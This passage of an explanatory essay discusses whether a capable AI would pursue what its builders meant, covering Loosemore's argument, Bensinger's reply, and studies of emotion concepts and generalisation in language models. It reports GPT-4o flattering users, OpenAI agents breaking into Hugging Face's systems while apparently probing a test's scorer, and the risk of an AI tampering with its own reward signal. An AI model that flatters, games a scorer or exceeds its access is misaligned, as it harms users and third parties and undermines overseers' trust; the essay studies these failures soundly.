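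1. An AI clever enough to put everyone on a drip would know that people don't want this and that it isn't what its builders meant.
2. It would also know that its own reasoning could be wrong.
3. An intelligent system that reaches a conclusion in massive conflict with everything else it knows will treat the conclusion as a mistake.
4. Therefore, the AI would not put everyone on a drip.

Loosemore adds that a system that ignored such conflicts would also make absurd mistakes about everything else, so it would never become powerful enough to be dangerous.

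Rob Bensinger, a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered an earlier version of this argument in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013). He agreed that a superintelligence would know what its builders meant, but argued that it would act on this knowledge only if doing what they meant was already its goal. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in response to Hibbard.

Bensinger's reply shows that the third premise is ambiguous. If the AI concludes that the drip gives people the happiness its builders had in mind, it has made a mistake and can correct it. If its goal is to raise dopamine, and it concludes that the drip raises dopamine, it hasn't made a mistake. Its goal conflicts with its builders' wishes, and it could know this. It also wouldn't have to make absurd mistakes elsewhere, because all its beliefs could be true.

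*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* distinguishes between misapplying a concept and having a different goal. Natural selection shaped primates to leave descendants, but humans invented condoms. They hadn't misapplied a concept of reproductive fitness, because fitness was never their goal. Similarly, a better concept of happiness would fix an AI that misapplies the concept, but not one that understands it perfectly and pursues something else.

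Loosemore's argument applies to an AI that is trying to do what its builders meant. The disagreement is about how hard such an AI is to build. Bensinger emphasises that builders would have to set the AI's goal while it was still too weak to understand them. Language models make this less of a problem, because they learn what people mean from text before anyone trains them to carry out tasks. Builders can therefore try to direct a model towards a concept it already has.

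But training can still direct it elsewhere. Even while GPT-4o was flattering people, it could presumably have explained why flattery is bad for them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. They very likely had the concepts to see that nobody had wanted this.

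### The concept inside a language model

Researchers can now study a language model's concepts directly, as well as its answers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate". To find each emotion's characteristic pattern, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions.

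Across 45 emotions, the main dimension along which these patterns differed correlated at .81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. So the model arranges emotions much as people do. The researchers weren't surprised, and suspect much simpler software would show something similar.

Another of their tests is closer to a case where the signs of happiness disagree. A user writes that he feels great because he has taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and his pain has gone. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000 and kept the cheerful words the same, the model's "terrified" pattern became stronger, so it reflected the danger and not just the user's report.

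This is reassuring about the model's understanding, but it doesn't make the patterns a good measure of happiness. The user is in danger, which is bad for his well-being, but he may really feel happy until the poisoning takes effect. Sofroniew and colleagues think the pattern reflects the model's assessment of the situation, not the speaker's feelings. They also found that the patterns represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and don't by themselves track how a particular person feels.

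The researchers could also switch the patterns on directly. When they added the "blissful" pattern while the model was considering an activity, the model became more likely to choose it. If builders used the "happy" pattern as a reward, an AI might therefore learn to produce the pattern without making anyone happy. This would be wireheading in the other sense, in which an AI tampers with its own reward signal.

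The builders would also want to know whether a model's judgements about people match what those people say. Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared the two in *Simulating Human Well-Being with Large Language Models* (2025), using survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. Four models captured broad patterns, such as the links between well-being and health or income, but were less accurate for countries that were poorly represented in their training data. This tests how well models predict life satisfaction in ordinary lives, which a model could do perfectly and still have no good answer about the man with the electrode. A better test would give models and people the same stories about Anna, from the proposed study, and compare their answers for each combination of signs.

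### Naive, guided and explicit generalisation

In 2026 Armstrong distinguished three ways an AI can extend what it has learned. In naive generalisation, it applies its existing categories to new cases without noticing that anything has changed. For example, a classifier whose training images show wolves only on snow may label any animal on a pale background a wolf. In guided generalisation, people keep monitoring and correcting the AI, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. In explicit generalisation, the AI itself recognises that a case is new in a way that matters, works out which concepts are relevant, and then reaches a verdict. It may still ask people for help, but it doesn't depend on them.

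Armstrong thinks current language models are good at reaching verdicts but poor at the steps before that. Given a description, they can discuss it from the point of view of many moral theories, but they are less likely to suspect that the description leaves out what matters most.

Armstrong illustrates this with an informal test of Claude Fable 5. According to an old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken to mock him. In Armstrong's version, which doesn't mention a chicken, a listener seizes "one of his fellows" by the neck and says that this small, pale and rather stupid individual isn't a real human. The model identified the individual as human. It even linked the scene to Plato's story and suggested that the listener should have used a plucked bird, but it missed the possibility that he was holding one.

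This anecdote involves only one question and one answer. Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading, since "fellow" usually means a person. A reader objected that Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, whereas the model had only a few words. A person reading the same words might well have made the same mistake. Armstrong is also looking for funding to build AIs that generalise explicitly, so he has an interest in showing that current models can't.

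His more general argument doesn't depend on the chicken. When an AI extends a concept to make predictions, it can check the extension against what happens. Physicists could refine the idea of heat, and biologists could abandon the idea of a vital force, because they learned from experiments what worked. An AI that extends "happiness" to use it as a goal has no such check. Its predictions about the face, words and brain of the man with the electrode could all come true whether or not it counts him as happy.
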